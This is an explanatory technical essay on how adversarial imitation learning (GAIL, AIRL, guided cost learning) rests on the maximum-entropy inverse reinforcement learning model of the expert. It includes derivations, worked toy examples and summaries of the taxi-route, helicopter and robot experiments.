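# How adversarial imitation learning inherits the maximum-entropy model of the expert

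## What does the maximum-entropy model say about an expert?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a behaviour from recordings of someone who can already perform it, called the expert or demonstrator. The simplest method copies the expert by fitting a function from situations to the actions the expert took in them. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward, a numerical score under which the expert's behaviour makes sense, and then trains a program to collect that reward. This approach is attractive for tasks such as walking or driving, which people perform easily but cannot readily write down as a formula. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that even putting a peg in a hole from camera images requires a non-trivial reward function.

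Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) train a program against a classifier that learns to distinguish the program's behaviour from the expert's. Both algorithms descend from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which models the expert as trading reward against randomness at a fixed rate. Someone who only ran the code might not notice that it rests on this theory of the expert.

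### The setting

Nearly all of this work uses a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution over starting states, a transition distribution T(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward r(s,a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 weights a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The process may stop after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, or run forever, in which case γ must be below 1 to keep the sum of rewards finite. Some papers minimise a cost c = −r instead.

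A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and π_E is the expert's policy. A policy's expected return is the average discounted sum of the rewards it collects. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximizes this return.

It often helps to forget the order of events and ask only how often a policy does what. The occupancy measure answers that question:

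ρ_π(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t P(S_t = s, A_t = a)

The occupancy measure ρ_π(s,a) is the discounted frequency with which the policy π visits each state-action pair. The expected return is Σ ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a) over all pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function. The policy can also be recovered from ρ_π, because π(a|s) is ρ_π(s,a) divided by the sum of ρ_π over all actions in state s.

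In a small example with one state and two actions, the expert picks the first action 90% of the time and the second 10%. If the expert repeats this choice forever with discount factor γ = 0.9, the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, of which 9 go to the first action and 1 to the second.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, and the problem has no unique answer. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer note that the best policy stays the same under rescaling of the reward and under potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering certain states and takes it back on leaving them. Other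 differences do change the best policy, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached, just as recordings of a driver on dry roads don't show what the driver would want on ice.

Suppose an expert takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If we assume the expert is optimal, both actions must be optimal, so they must have the same reward. We would infer the same thing from an expert who chose by flipping a coin. That seems wrong, since it ignores the expert's preference for one action, which a human observer would notice first.

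Going further requires a behavioural model, which Skalse and Abate (2024) define in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as an assumption about how a policy depends on a reward. They observe that most such models amount to some form of noisy optimality. They also distinguish two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. An inferred reward that misses the expert's real aims is acceptable when the goal is a competent imitator, provided the imitation is good, but not when the goal is to learn what those aims are.

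### Matching averages, then maximising entropy

The maximum-entropy model grew out of an idea of Abbeel and Ng from 2004. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). For a driver, the features might be miles of motorway and number of left turns, and the weights θ measure how much the driver minds each. Their idea was to find a policy whose expected discounted feature totals equal the expert's. Because the expected return is linear in those totals, this policy has the same expected return as the expert whatever θ is, so the imitator doesn't need to learn θ.

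Unfortunately the matching condition is loose. Ziebart and colleagues point out that when the demonstrations are imperfect, matching them may take a mixture of several policies, and many different mixtures will do. Some of these would favour one route over another for no reason in the data. To choose among them they turned to the principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes had proposed in 1957: of all the probability distributions that fit the known facts, take the one with the highest entropy, that is, the most uncertain one. Applied to whole paths ζ in a deterministic environment, with feature totals f_ζ, the principle gives

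P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a better path is exponentially more likely than a worse one.

The 2008 paper is the origin of the approach. Its mature form, maximum causal entropy, came two years later, in Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, and at length in the doctoral thesis of Ziebart (2010), *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Causal entropy adds up the randomness of the individual action choices, each conditioned only on what the agent knows when it acts:

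H(π) = E_π[ Σ_t −γ^t log π(A_t|S_t) ]

The problem is to maximise H(π) over all policies, subject to F(π) = F(π_E), where F is the vector of expected discounted feature totals. H(π) differs from the entropy of whole trajectories only where the environment is random.

The standard tool for a constrained problem is the Lagrangian, which turns the constraint into a penalty with a multiplier for each feature:

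Λ(π,θ) = H(π) + θ·(F(π) − F(π_E))

For each θ, we find the policy that maximises Λ, then choose the θ that makes this maximum as small as possible. The term θ·F(π_E) does not depend on π, so it can be ignored in the inner step. The term θ·F(π) is the expected return of π under the reward θ·φ. The inner step is therefore a reinforcement learning problem with an entropy bonus, and the multipliers, introduced to enforce a constraint, act as reward weights. Each component of θ is the rate at which the solution gives up entropy for one more unit of the corresponding feature. Gleave and Toyer justify calling θ a reward by the similarity between the resulting equations and the ordinary ones, but they qualify the term with "(somewhat)".

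Convexity guarantees that this procedure finds the true optimum. Ziebart and colleagues treat the problem as convex, writing it in terms of the joint probability of an entire action sequence given the states revealed along the way. Gleave and Toyer write it in terms of the separate action probabilities at each step, where it is not convex in general, and solve the optimality conditions directly. Both arrive at the same policy.

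### The soft-optimal policy

Write the entropy bonus with an explicit weight α, the temperature. The model expert maximises

E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(S_t,A_t) − α log π(A_t|S_t) ) ]

The papers just cited set α to 1, so it doesn't appear in their equations. This choice seems harmless because multiplying H by α in the Lagrangian doesn't change the matched policy and multiplies every reward weight by α.

The solution comes from working backwards from the last decision. In the final state the agent chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise Σ_a π(a)(r(a) − α log π(a)), subject to the probabilities summing to one. Differentiating with respect to π(a), with a multiplier μ for the sum, gives r(a) − α log π(a) − α + μ = 0. Hence log π(a) equals r(a)/α plus a constant that is the same for all actions, and π(a) is proportional to exp(r(a)/α). Substituting this back in, the best attainable value is α log Σ_a exp(r(a)/α).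 That number is what it is worth to arrive in the state, so it enters the calculation one step earlier, and the argument repeats. The result is a pair of equations, the soft Bellman equations:

Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V_soft(s′) ]

V_soft(s) = α log Σ_a exp( Q_soft(s,a)/α )

and a policy:

π(a|s) = exp( (Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s)) / α )

Q_soft is the value of taking an action now and following the same policy afterwards, including the entropy of later choices. V_soft is the value of being in the state. An agent that follows this policy is soft-optimal. The difference Q_soft − V_soft is the soft advantage A, which equals α log π(a|s) for a soft-optimal agent. AIRL relies on this identity. With an infinite horizon, the soft values are a fixed point of the same equations, and this fixed point is unique for γ below 1.

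Replacing the log-sum-exp with a maximum recovers the classical equations for an optimal policy, as Ziebart and colleagues remark. The temperature α controls how far the soft values are from the classical ones. For n actions, V_soft lies between the largest Q_soft and that value plus α log n. As α goes to 0, this gap closes and all the probability moves to the best action. As α goes to infinity, the entropy bonus outweighs the rewards, and the agent picks uniformly at random if every state offers the same actions and the horizon is fixed. Real uses of the model fall between these limits. When researchers use the same quantity to describe how reliably a person picks the better option, they usually write it as the inverse, the rationality parameter β = 1/α.

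Back to the 90/10 expert. With a single decision, Q_soft is just the reward, and the ratio of the two action probabilities is exp((r₁ − r₂)/α). Setting this equal to 9 gives

r₁ − r₂ = α ln 9

which is about 2.20 at α = 1. If the second action has reward 0, the first has reward 2.20, V_soft is ln(9 + 1) = ln 10, or about 2.30, and the soft advantages are −0.105 and −2.303, which are the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1. Rewards of 102.20 and 100 would do equally well, since only the gap shows up in behaviour. The gap also stays the same if the choice recurs for ever, because whatever comes next is worth the same after either action. So the preference that the assumption of perfect optimality threw away has become a number.

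### Learning the weights, and two readings of the result

When there are many states and features, the algorithm finds θ iteratively, using the slope of the inner maximum with respect to θ. This slope is F(π) − F(π_E), the model's feature totals minus the expert's. Each iteration solves the soft Bellman equations for the current θ, runs the resulting policy forward to get its feature totals, and raises the weight of any feature whose total is higher for the expert than for the model. For the 90/10 expert, take a single feature, equal to 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, with α = 1. At θ = 0 the model picks the first action half the time, so its feature total is 0.5, below the expert's 0.9, and θ goes up. The process stops when the model's total also reaches 0.9, at θ = ln 9.

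Someone who had never heard of maximum entropy could have reached the same place. Suppose one simply declares that the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in the family, and looks for the θ under which the recorded actions are most probable. Gleave and Toyer show that the gradient of this log-likelihood is the same feature difference with the sign turned round, so climbing the likelihood and descending the dual are one procedure. (When γ is below 1, the log-probability of an action at step t has to count with weight γ^t for this to hold, and the demonstrations have to be plentiful enough to reflect the true transition probabilities.) With the temperature written in, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

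(1/α) ( E_{π_E}[ Σ_t γ^t r_θ(S_t,A_t) ] − E[ V_soft(S_0) ] )

The first term is larger when r_θ gives high reward to what the expert did. The second term penalizes making reward easy to get, since V_soft at the start is the most that any policy could get from r_θ, including the entropy bonus. Making the reward high everywhere therefore gains nothing. A reward fits well when the expert does nearly as well under it as any policy could.

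The likelihood version also applies when a neural network replaces the weighted sum of features, as the adversarial algorithms require. Gleave and Toyer say that the original justification, based on matched features and maximum entropy, no longer applies when the reward is non-linear, though the method still appears to work well in practice.

On the maximum-entropy reading, the randomness in the policy represents the modeller's ignorance. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) similarly describes finding a "most non-committal" reward among the many that fit. In support of this approach, Ziebart and colleagues prove that, among predictors of the expert's actions, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss, where the worst case ranges over every way of behaving that has the observed feature totals. (Log loss is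 the average negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened.) The theorem assumes nothing about the expert beyond the observed feature totals.

On the likelihood reading, the randomness belongs to the expert, so the formula π = exp((Q_soft − V_soft)/α) is a claim about how a particular person or machine chooses, and it can be false. I think the first reading justifies using the learned policy, but only the likelihood reading justifies interpreting the learned reward. A policy that matches the expert's feature totals performs as well as the expert under any reward linear in those features, even if the model of the expert is false. But we can treat the fitted θ as what the expert cares about only if the expert chose in the way the formula describes.

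### What kind of mistakes the model expert makes

If one action's Q_soft is lower than another's by Δ, the odds of the expert taking the worse action instead of the better one are exp(−Δ/α). An action whose Q_soft is lower by 2.3α is ten times less likely than the better one, and an action whose Q_soft is lower by 4.6α is a hundred times less likely. Every action has a nonzero probability, however bad it is. Gleave and Toyer consider this a main attraction of the model when the demonstrators are human, because a single clumsy move in the recordings would otherwise be impossible under every interesting reward.

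Given the state, the expert's slips are independent of earlier choices. They also have no systematic bias. In every state the most probable action is the one with the highest Q_soft, so the model cannot represent an expert who reliably takes the worse of two actions.

People do err systematically. Skalse and Abate mention two well-documented patterns that standard models leave out. Many people discount the future hyperbolically, giving the immediate moment so much weight that they abandon their own plans when it arrives, and many are sensitive to risk in ways that expected return does not capture. Someone might resolve every evening to go to bed after one episode, and every evening watch three. If staying up were a random slip with probability 0.1, twenty such evenings in a row would have probability 10^−20. Under the model, this behavior is much more probable if the person prefers three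 episodes to sleep.

The soft-optimal agent does have one consistent preference, which is to keep its options open. In an example from the 2008 paper, three routes of equal reward lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a first road and split later. The maximum-entropy model gives each route probability 1/3, so the agent takes the shared road two times in three. Under the soft Bellman equations, having two equally good continuations at the split is worth α ln 2 more than having one. The agent therefore prefers the shared road at every positive temperature, however small. Because entropy is part of the model expert's objective, this preference does not count as a mistake.

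The closely related Boltzmann-rational model lacks this feature. Its agent picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the value of taking an action now and acting optimally afterward. It takes each road out of A half the time, so the lone route gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. The two models agree on a single decision, so they fit the 90/10 expert equally well, but they differ when one choice leads to another.

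Ziebart and colleagues tested whether the maximum-entropy or the Boltzmann-rational model better describes real drivers. They collected GPS traces covering more than 100,000 miles from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks, and represented the road network as a decision process with over 300,000 road segments as states. They fitted each model on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from the start and destination. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven. The overlap was 77.3% for the Boltzmann-rational model, 77.7% for the highest-reward path under that model's weights, and 72.4% for the fastest route. The drivers' actual paths had an average log-probability of −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the Boltzmann-rational model.

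These differences were statistically significant, and the improvement in log-probability was substantial. But the comparison was with other simple models, and a lead of about one percentage point in route overlap does not show that taxi drivers' departures from the best route are independent slips. A driver's persistent dislike of one bridge, for example, would lower the scores of all the models.

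In a second experiment, from the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues took a controller that was optimal for hovering a simulated helicopter, added noise to its actions, and recorded five imperfect flights of 100 steps each. An earlier method, which searches for a cost that makes the demonstrations look optimal, learned a poor controller, because no cost made any optimal flight match the recorded features. The maximum causal entropy method recovered a cost whose optimal controller did better on the true cost than the demonstrations had. But the method was built for demonstrators like this one, an optimiser with random noise added, so we can learn little from the result about an expert who errs systematically.

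### Energy-based models and generative adversarial networks

The adversarial algorithms reach this theory through two further ideas from machine learning. An energy-based model gives each possible object x an energy E(x), which can be any real number, and sets

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

with Z = Σ_x exp(−E(x)), or an integral if x is continuous. Z is the partition function. Low energy means high probability, and adding the same constant to every energy changes nothing, because Z absorbs it. The convenience is that a neural network can output E without any constraint. The price is Z, which runs over every possible object, and for something like all the trajectories of a robot nobody can compute it. A soft-optimal expert is an energy-based model in each state, with energy −Q_soft/α and partition function exp(V_soft/α). The 2008 distribution over paths is one too, with energy equal to minus the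 reward of the path. For the 90/10 expert at α = 1 the energies are −2.20 and 0, and Z is 10.

A generative adversarial network learns to produce samples that resemble a dataset without ever writing down a probability for them. It has two parts. The generator turns random noise into samples, which gives it some density q(x), while the data have density p(x). The discriminator D(x) is a classifier that estimates the probability that x came from the data. It trains to minimise the usual classification loss, −E_p[log D(x)] − E_q[log(1 − D(x))], and the generator trains to make that loss larger. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator maximises p log D + q log(1 − D) separately at each x. The derivative is p/D − q/(1 − D), and setting it to zero gives

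D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

With this discriminator, the loss equals log 4 minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The generator therefore does best when q = p, where D is 1/2 everywhere and the discriminator does no better than chance. Suppose the data are the 90/10 expert's choices and the generator is a learner that chooses each action with probability 0.5. The best discriminator outputs 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 for the first action and 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 for the second. Its odds, D/(1 − D), are 1.8 and 0.2, which are the ratios p/q. Multiplying each ratio by the learner's probability of 0.5 recovers the expert's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whose log ratio is 2.20.

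## How does training a generative adversarial network become inverse reinforcement learning?

In the 90/10 example, multiplying the discriminator's odds by the learner's own probabilities gave back the expert's probabilities, and the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's two probabilities was the expert's reward gap. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) builds that multiplication into the discriminator and applies it to whole trajectories. It proves that a generative adversarial network of this kind is a sampling algorithm for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Most of the proof is algebra that would hold for any expert. The assumption about the expert enters through a single, easily missed substitution.

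### The likelihood and its intractable sum

A trajectory τ is the record of one whole attempt at a task, τ = (s_1, a_1, …, s_T, a_T). The derivation uses costs, so c = −r in what follows, and the cost of a trajectory is the undiscounted sum of its step costs, c_θ(τ) = Σ_t c_θ(s_t, a_t). The parameters θ are now the weights of a neural network. The model of the expert is the 2008 distribution over paths, rewritten with a cost:

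p_θ(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Z, with Z = Σ_τ exp(−c_θ(τ))

The cost is the energy and the temperature is 1, so one extra unit of cost makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.72 times less likely. In this form, the formula applies only to deterministic environments.

If a task has only three possible trajectories, with costs 0, 1 and 2, the values of exp(−c) are 1, 0.368 and 0.135. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 1.503, gives model probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

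Let p be the distribution that the expert's trajectories really come from. Fitting the cost by maximum likelihood means minimising the average of −log p_θ over those trajectories:

L(θ) = E_p[c_θ(τ)] + log Z

The gradient of L is E_p[∂c_θ] − E_{p_θ}[∂c_θ], where ∂ is the derivative with respect to θ. Each training step lowers the cost of what the expert did and raises the cost of what the current model would do. If the cost is linear in features, the gradient is the same difference of feature totals that the older algorithm used.

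In the toy task, computing Z takes two additions, but a task with two actions and 100 steps has 2^100 trajectories to sum over. Ziebart and colleagues could compute Z exactly for their taxi drivers by dynamic programming, because a road map is discrete and shows which road leads where. A robot arm's positions are continuous, and often nobody has an accurate model of how a given motor torque will move it.

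### Estimating Z with a policy

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the sum with an average over samples. Their method, which goes by the name of the paper, rests on importance sampling. For any distribution q that gives every trajectory some probability,

Z = Σ_τ q(τ) · exp(−c_θ(τ))/q(τ) = E_q[ exp(−c_θ(τ)) / q(τ) ]

So we can estimate the partition function by drawing trajectories from q and averaging exp(−c)/q. If q is uniform over the three trajectories, the ratios are 3, 1.10 and 0.41, and their average is again 1.503.

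Any such q gives the right answer with enough samples, but with few samples the choice of q matters a great deal. Suppose q picks the lowest-cost trajectory only 1% of the time and splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two. The ratios become 100, 0.74 and 0.27. About 90% of ten-sample batches will miss the lowest-cost trajectory, and those batches put Z at about 0.51 on average. If q instead equals p_θ, the ratio is 1.503 for every trajectory, so a single sample gives Z exactly.

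The best sampler is therefore the model itself, which is just what nobody can sample from directly. Guided cost learning trains a policy towards it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. Here it works out as

KL(q ‖ p_θ) = E_q[c_θ(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)] + log Z

Since log Z does not depend on q, the policy should minimise its expected cost minus its entropy. This is reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus at temperature 1, and when the environment is deterministic, the solution is the soft-optimal policy. The entropy bonus comes from wanting an accurate estimate of Z for a model that already has the form exp(−c)/Z, so it needs no psychological justification here.

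Most earlier methods solved a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate cost. Guided cost learning instead updates the cost inside the policy optimization loop. On each iteration, it runs the current policy a few times (five in the simulated experiments), updates the cost using all the trajectories collected so far, and improves the policy a little under the new cost.

The estimate of Z is badly wrong when q misses low-cost trajectories, and the demonstrations have low cost because training keeps lowering it. If no sample from q resembles a demonstration, the network can lower the cost of the demonstrations without limit. E_p[c] then keeps falling while the estimated Z stays the same, so the objective has no minimum. Finn and colleagues report that this happened frequently when they trained on small batches, so they added the demonstrations to the samples from which they estimate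 Z. Lowering the cost of a demonstration then also raises the estimate, which prevents the objective from falling without limit.

The samples now come from the mixture μ = ½p + ½q, so the ratio's denominator must be the density of μ, which depends on the unknown density p. For the robots, the team fitted a Gaussian to the demonstrated trajectories and used its density in place of p. In the connection paper, the current model p_θ replaces p, and the proof depends on that choice.

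Guided cost learning worked on a physical robot, the PR2 research robot. People guided its arm through 20 to 30 demonstrations of placing a dish in a rack and of pouring almonds from one cup into another. The learned policy placed the dish every time, while the rival method, which estimates Z from a fixed set of samples, never did. In the pouring task, 84.7% of the almonds ended up in the target cup, against 10% for the rival. But when the experimenters used the finished cost to train a new policy for new cup positions, the figure fell to 34%. Finn and colleagues concluded that the learned costs for complex skills tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and noted that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. That is enough if the goal is only to perform the task, but the poor transfer is a reason to doubt that the cost describes what the demonstrator wanted.

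A smaller experiment tested the theory more directly. It simulated a point mass steering to a target and checked whether the method could recover a known random distribution from 40 demonstrations. With both the entropy term and the importance weights, the method came close to the right mean and variance. Without the entropy term, the mean was still about right but the variance was zero. Without the weights, the variance was much too large. Both are therefore needed to reproduce how random the expert is, and checking only average behaviour would not have revealed that either was missing.

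### A discriminator with the policy's density inside

In the adversarial network, the generator is the policy, and its samples are trajectories with density q(τ). An ordinary discriminator is a neural network with one unrestricted output ℓ(τ), the log-odds that τ came from the expert. The corresponding probability is D(τ) = 1/(1 + exp(−ℓ(τ))). For the optimal discriminator, ℓ(τ) = log p(τ) − log q(τ), where p is the density of the expert's trajectories.

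An image generator usually cannot report the density of its own samples. A policy can: in a deterministic environment with a fixed start, log q(τ) is the sum of log π(a_t|s_t) along the trajectory. Finn and colleagues therefore put q in by hand and leave the network with only the expert's density to estimate:

D(τ) = p̃(τ) / ( p̃(τ) + q(τ) )

Nothing has been assumed yet. Whatever an unrestricted network outputs, the choice p̃ = q·exp(ℓ) gives the same D. Then comes the substitution p̃ = exp(−c_θ)/Z:

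D_θ(τ) = ( exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z ) / ( exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z + q(τ) )

The log-odds of this discriminator are

log( D_θ / (1 − D_θ) ) = −c_θ(τ) − log Z − log q(τ)

In code the change is tiny. The network outputs −c_θ, a single trainable number plays the part of −log Z, and the program subtracts log q before the final sigmoid. For the three trajectories, with q uniform so that −log q = 1.099, and with log Z = 0.408, the values are:

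| Trajectory | Cost | Model probability | Log-odds | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.665 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Second | 1 | 0.245 | −0.31 | 0.42 |
| Third | 2 | 0.090 | −1.31 | 0.21 |

The formula gives 0 − 0.408 + 1.099 = 0.69 for the first trajectory, and so does the direct route, log(0.665/0.333).

The substitution exp(−c_θ)/Z introduces the soft-optimal expert, but the form alone assumes little, because any density that is positive everywhere can be written this way with c = −log p. It becomes a claim about the expert when c is a sum of step costs, each depending only on the current state and action, and that sum is interpreted as what the expert wants to keep low. The odds between any two trajectories must then depend only on their difference in cost, with each unit of difference changing the odds by the same factor. Such a sum may not fit a demonstrator whose choices depend on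 what happened ten steps ago. It may perfectly fit one with a steady bias, but the cost will then contain the bias. A generic discriminator estimates how much more often the expert produces a given trajectory than the learner does, without assuming anything about why.

The new form is useful even without a theory of experts because its optimum, exp(−c_θ)/Z = p, does not depend on q. The ideal cost therefore stays the same while the policy changes, which Finn and colleagues suggest may make training more stable. Once the policy matches the expert, the ℓ of an ordinary discriminator is zero and carries no information, but in the new form log q cancels the rest of the expression and c_θ still equals −log p up to a constant.

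### The proof

The discriminator minimises the usual classification loss, −E_p[log D_θ] − E_q[log(1 − D_θ)]. Write μ̃ = ½exp(−c_θ)/Z + ½q for the density that the model attributes to the mixture μ. Then D_θ is exp(−c_θ)/Z divided by 2μ̃, and 1 − D_θ is q divided by 2μ̃. Inserting both and collecting terms gives

L_D = log Z + E_p[c_θ] − E_q[log q] + 2E_μ[log μ̃] + log 4

Consider Z first, which the discriminator treats as a free number. Only log Z and the μ̃ term depend on it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

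1/Z = E_μ[ exp(−c_θ) / (Z² μ̃) ], and hence Z = E_μ[ exp(−c_θ) / μ̃ ]

The right-hand side is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function from guided cost learning, with the demonstrations mixed into the samples and the current model in place of the demonstrations' unknown density. Training the classifier's bias to minimize classification loss therefore estimates the partition function without a separate objective for it.

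Next, the derivative with respect to θ. The cost appears in E_p[c_θ] and inside μ̃, so

∂L_D = E_p[∂c_θ] − E_μ[ (exp(−c_θ)/Z) ∂c_θ / μ̃ ]

The likelihood objective of guided cost learning is E_p[c_θ] + log E_μ[exp(−c_θ)/μ̃]. Its derivative, with μ̃ held constant, is

E_p[∂c_θ] − E_μ[ exp(−c_θ) ∂c_θ / μ̃ ] / E_μ[ exp(−c_θ)/μ̃ ]

By the result for Z, the last denominator is Z, so the two derivatives are equal. We can hold μ̃ constant in the likelihood objective because it only corrects for how the samples were drawn, and changing the cost does not redraw them. This rule does not apply to the discriminator's loss, which the proof differentiates in full. If we also differentiated through the weights in the likelihood objective, the two derivatives would no longer be equal.

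That leaves the policy. Researchers train generators with two common losses, E_q[log(1 − D)] and −E_q[log D]. Finn and colleagues add them, which makes the policy's loss minus its average log-odds:

E_q[log(1 − D_θ) − log D_θ] = E_q[c_θ] + E_q[log q] + log Z

Z is constant while the policy trains, so the policy minimizes expected cost minus entropy. Guided cost learning trains its sampler with the same loss. Using the sum of the two losses is an important choice because neither loss alone produces this expression.

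In the toy task, a uniform policy has expected cost 1 and entropy 1.099, so its cost minus entropy is −0.10. A policy that always takes the lowest-cost trajectory has cost 0 and entropy 0, so its difference is 0. A policy that chooses the trajectories with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 has expected cost 0.425 and entropy 0.832. Its difference is −0.41, which equals −log Z and is the lowest value any policy can reach.

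### How exact is the equivalence?

The discriminator's gradient equals the gradient of an estimate of the likelihood, which may differ from the gradient of the likelihood itself. The estimate is correct when μ̃ is the true density of the samples, but μ̃ uses the model's guess at the expert's density in place of the real one.

Suppose the expert takes the three trajectories with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, while the model still has the costs 0, 1 and 2 and q is uniform. The classifier's best value of Z is then about 1.30, but the true sum is 1.50. Finn and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, but that is strictly true only if the density they use for the demonstrations is correct.

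Noise contrastive estimation, which Dai and Du (2026) describe in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, fits an energy by training a classifier to separate data from artificial noise of known density. The classifier's log-odds are minus the energy, minus the log of the noise density, minus a learned constant. The density-aware discriminator has the same form, so training it is noise contrastive estimation with the policy as the source of noise. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the data exactly, the classifier finds it, given enough data, and the learned constant is then the true log Z. Dai and Du show that at other settings the classifier's gradient differs from the likelihood's.

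The cost must be flexible enough to represent the expert's distribution. If each trajectory has its own free cost, the classifier and maximum likelihood both recover the expert's exact probabilities. But suppose the costs of three trajectories are restricted to θ times 0, 1 and 2, which cannot represent the expert's probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Maximum likelihood then gives θ = 0.47, while a classifier trained against a uniform policy gives θ = 0.40. The recovered cost therefore depends partly on the policy used for comparison.

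The discrepancy disappears if the policy keeps up. When q equals the current model p_θ, the mixture density μ̃ is simply p_θ, the classifier's Z is exact, and its gradient becomes

½( E_p[∂c_θ] − E_{p_θ}[∂c_θ] )

This is half the likelihood gradient, so it points in the same direction and is zero at the same point. In the restricted family, a policy that fully adapted to each new cost would also bring the classifier to 0.47. Real training alternates short updates to the classifier and the policy, so the policy may not have fully adapted to the current cost.

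A policy whose density is computable can be trained more simply by maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions, an early method known as behavioural cloning. Finn and colleagues argue against doing this when the policy has limited capacity, because maximum likelihood spreads such a policy over everything the expert did, including the space in between. Suppose some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, and the policy can represent only one bell-shaped range of steering angles. Maximum likelihood centres that range on the obstacle. Minimising KL(q ‖ p_θ) penalises behaviour to which the model assigns low probability, so this policy would do better by concentrating on one side. The argument requires the cost network to be more flexible than the policy, which is usually easy to arrange. Cloned policies also drift, because a small error leads to a situation missing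 from the recordings, where the next error is larger. The connection paper has no experiments of its own and cites earlier successes of inverse reinforcement learning, such as the pouring robot, as evidence.

### When the generator's density is unknown

Image-generation researchers tried to combine energy functions with adversarial training at about the same time, but they could not compute the generator's density q. How much of the energy function their methods can recover depends on what they use in place of q.

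Dai and Du point out that an ordinary adversarial network contains the energy in principle, since −E = ℓ + log q up to a constant, but the energy can't be recovered without log q. GAIL also uses an unrestricted discriminator and leaves out the policy's density, so its cost stays implicit, as Finn and colleagues note.

In a 2016 paper on directed generative models, Kim and Bengio trained an energy function together with a generator that learns to produce varied, low-energy samples. Because they could not evaluate the generator's density q, they used no importance weights and treated the generator's samples as samples from the model. This biases their estimate of the partition function until the generator samples correctly from the distribution defined by the energy. The version that uses q to compute importance weights can still find the right energy with an imperfect generator, provided the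 energy network is flexible enough.

In 2016, Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it, as the discriminator. The energy of an image is its rebuilding error. Training the discriminator lowers this energy on real images and raises it on generated ones, up to a margin m. The generator is trained to produce images with low energy, and its objective has no entropy term.

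Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that this energy need not describe the data once training ends. At the optimum the generator matches the data, but the energy of real images can take any value between 0 and m, differently for each image. The generator's only training signal is the discriminator's rating. If the discriminator still rated some real images above others, the generator would shift towards those images and stop matching the data, so the match is stable only when the discriminator rates all real images equally.

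To keep the information, they gave the generator a second signal, a convex function K of its distribution:

max over c, min over q: E_q[c(x)] − E_p[c(x)] + K(q)

The generator still ends at q = p, for any such K. The cost that remains depends entirely on K. If K is minus the entropy, the cost is −log p plus a constant, the same answer as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. If K is half the sum of squared probabilities, the cost is −p plus a constant. If K is constant, the cost is flat wherever there are data. (Where the data have zero probability, the cost is undetermined in all three cases, except that it cannot be lower than the formula for the data region would give.)

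For an expert who follows three trajectories with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the entropy term gives evenly spaced costs of 0, 1 and 2. The squared term gives gaps of 0.42 and 0.15, so the first gap is 2.7 times the second. The demonstrations and the final policy are identical in both cases, and both costs rank the trajectories in the same order. The gaps differ only because of the choice of K, so the equal spacing reflects the entropy term as well as the expert's behavior.

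Dai and colleagues tested this on points in a plane drawn from known distributions. All the models they compared generated convincing samples. The ordinary network and the one with constant K had flat discriminators over the data, while the entropy-regularised ones recovered the shape of the density. But without q the entropy has to be estimated, and the quality of the estimate matters. For a distribution with 90% of its points in one cluster and 10% in another, an estimate based on each sample's nearest neighbours got the proportions right. A lower bound on the entropy, which scales better to large images, gave the lower energy to the rarer cluster. A reward learned that way would reverse the expert's preference, and the error would not be visible in the samples.

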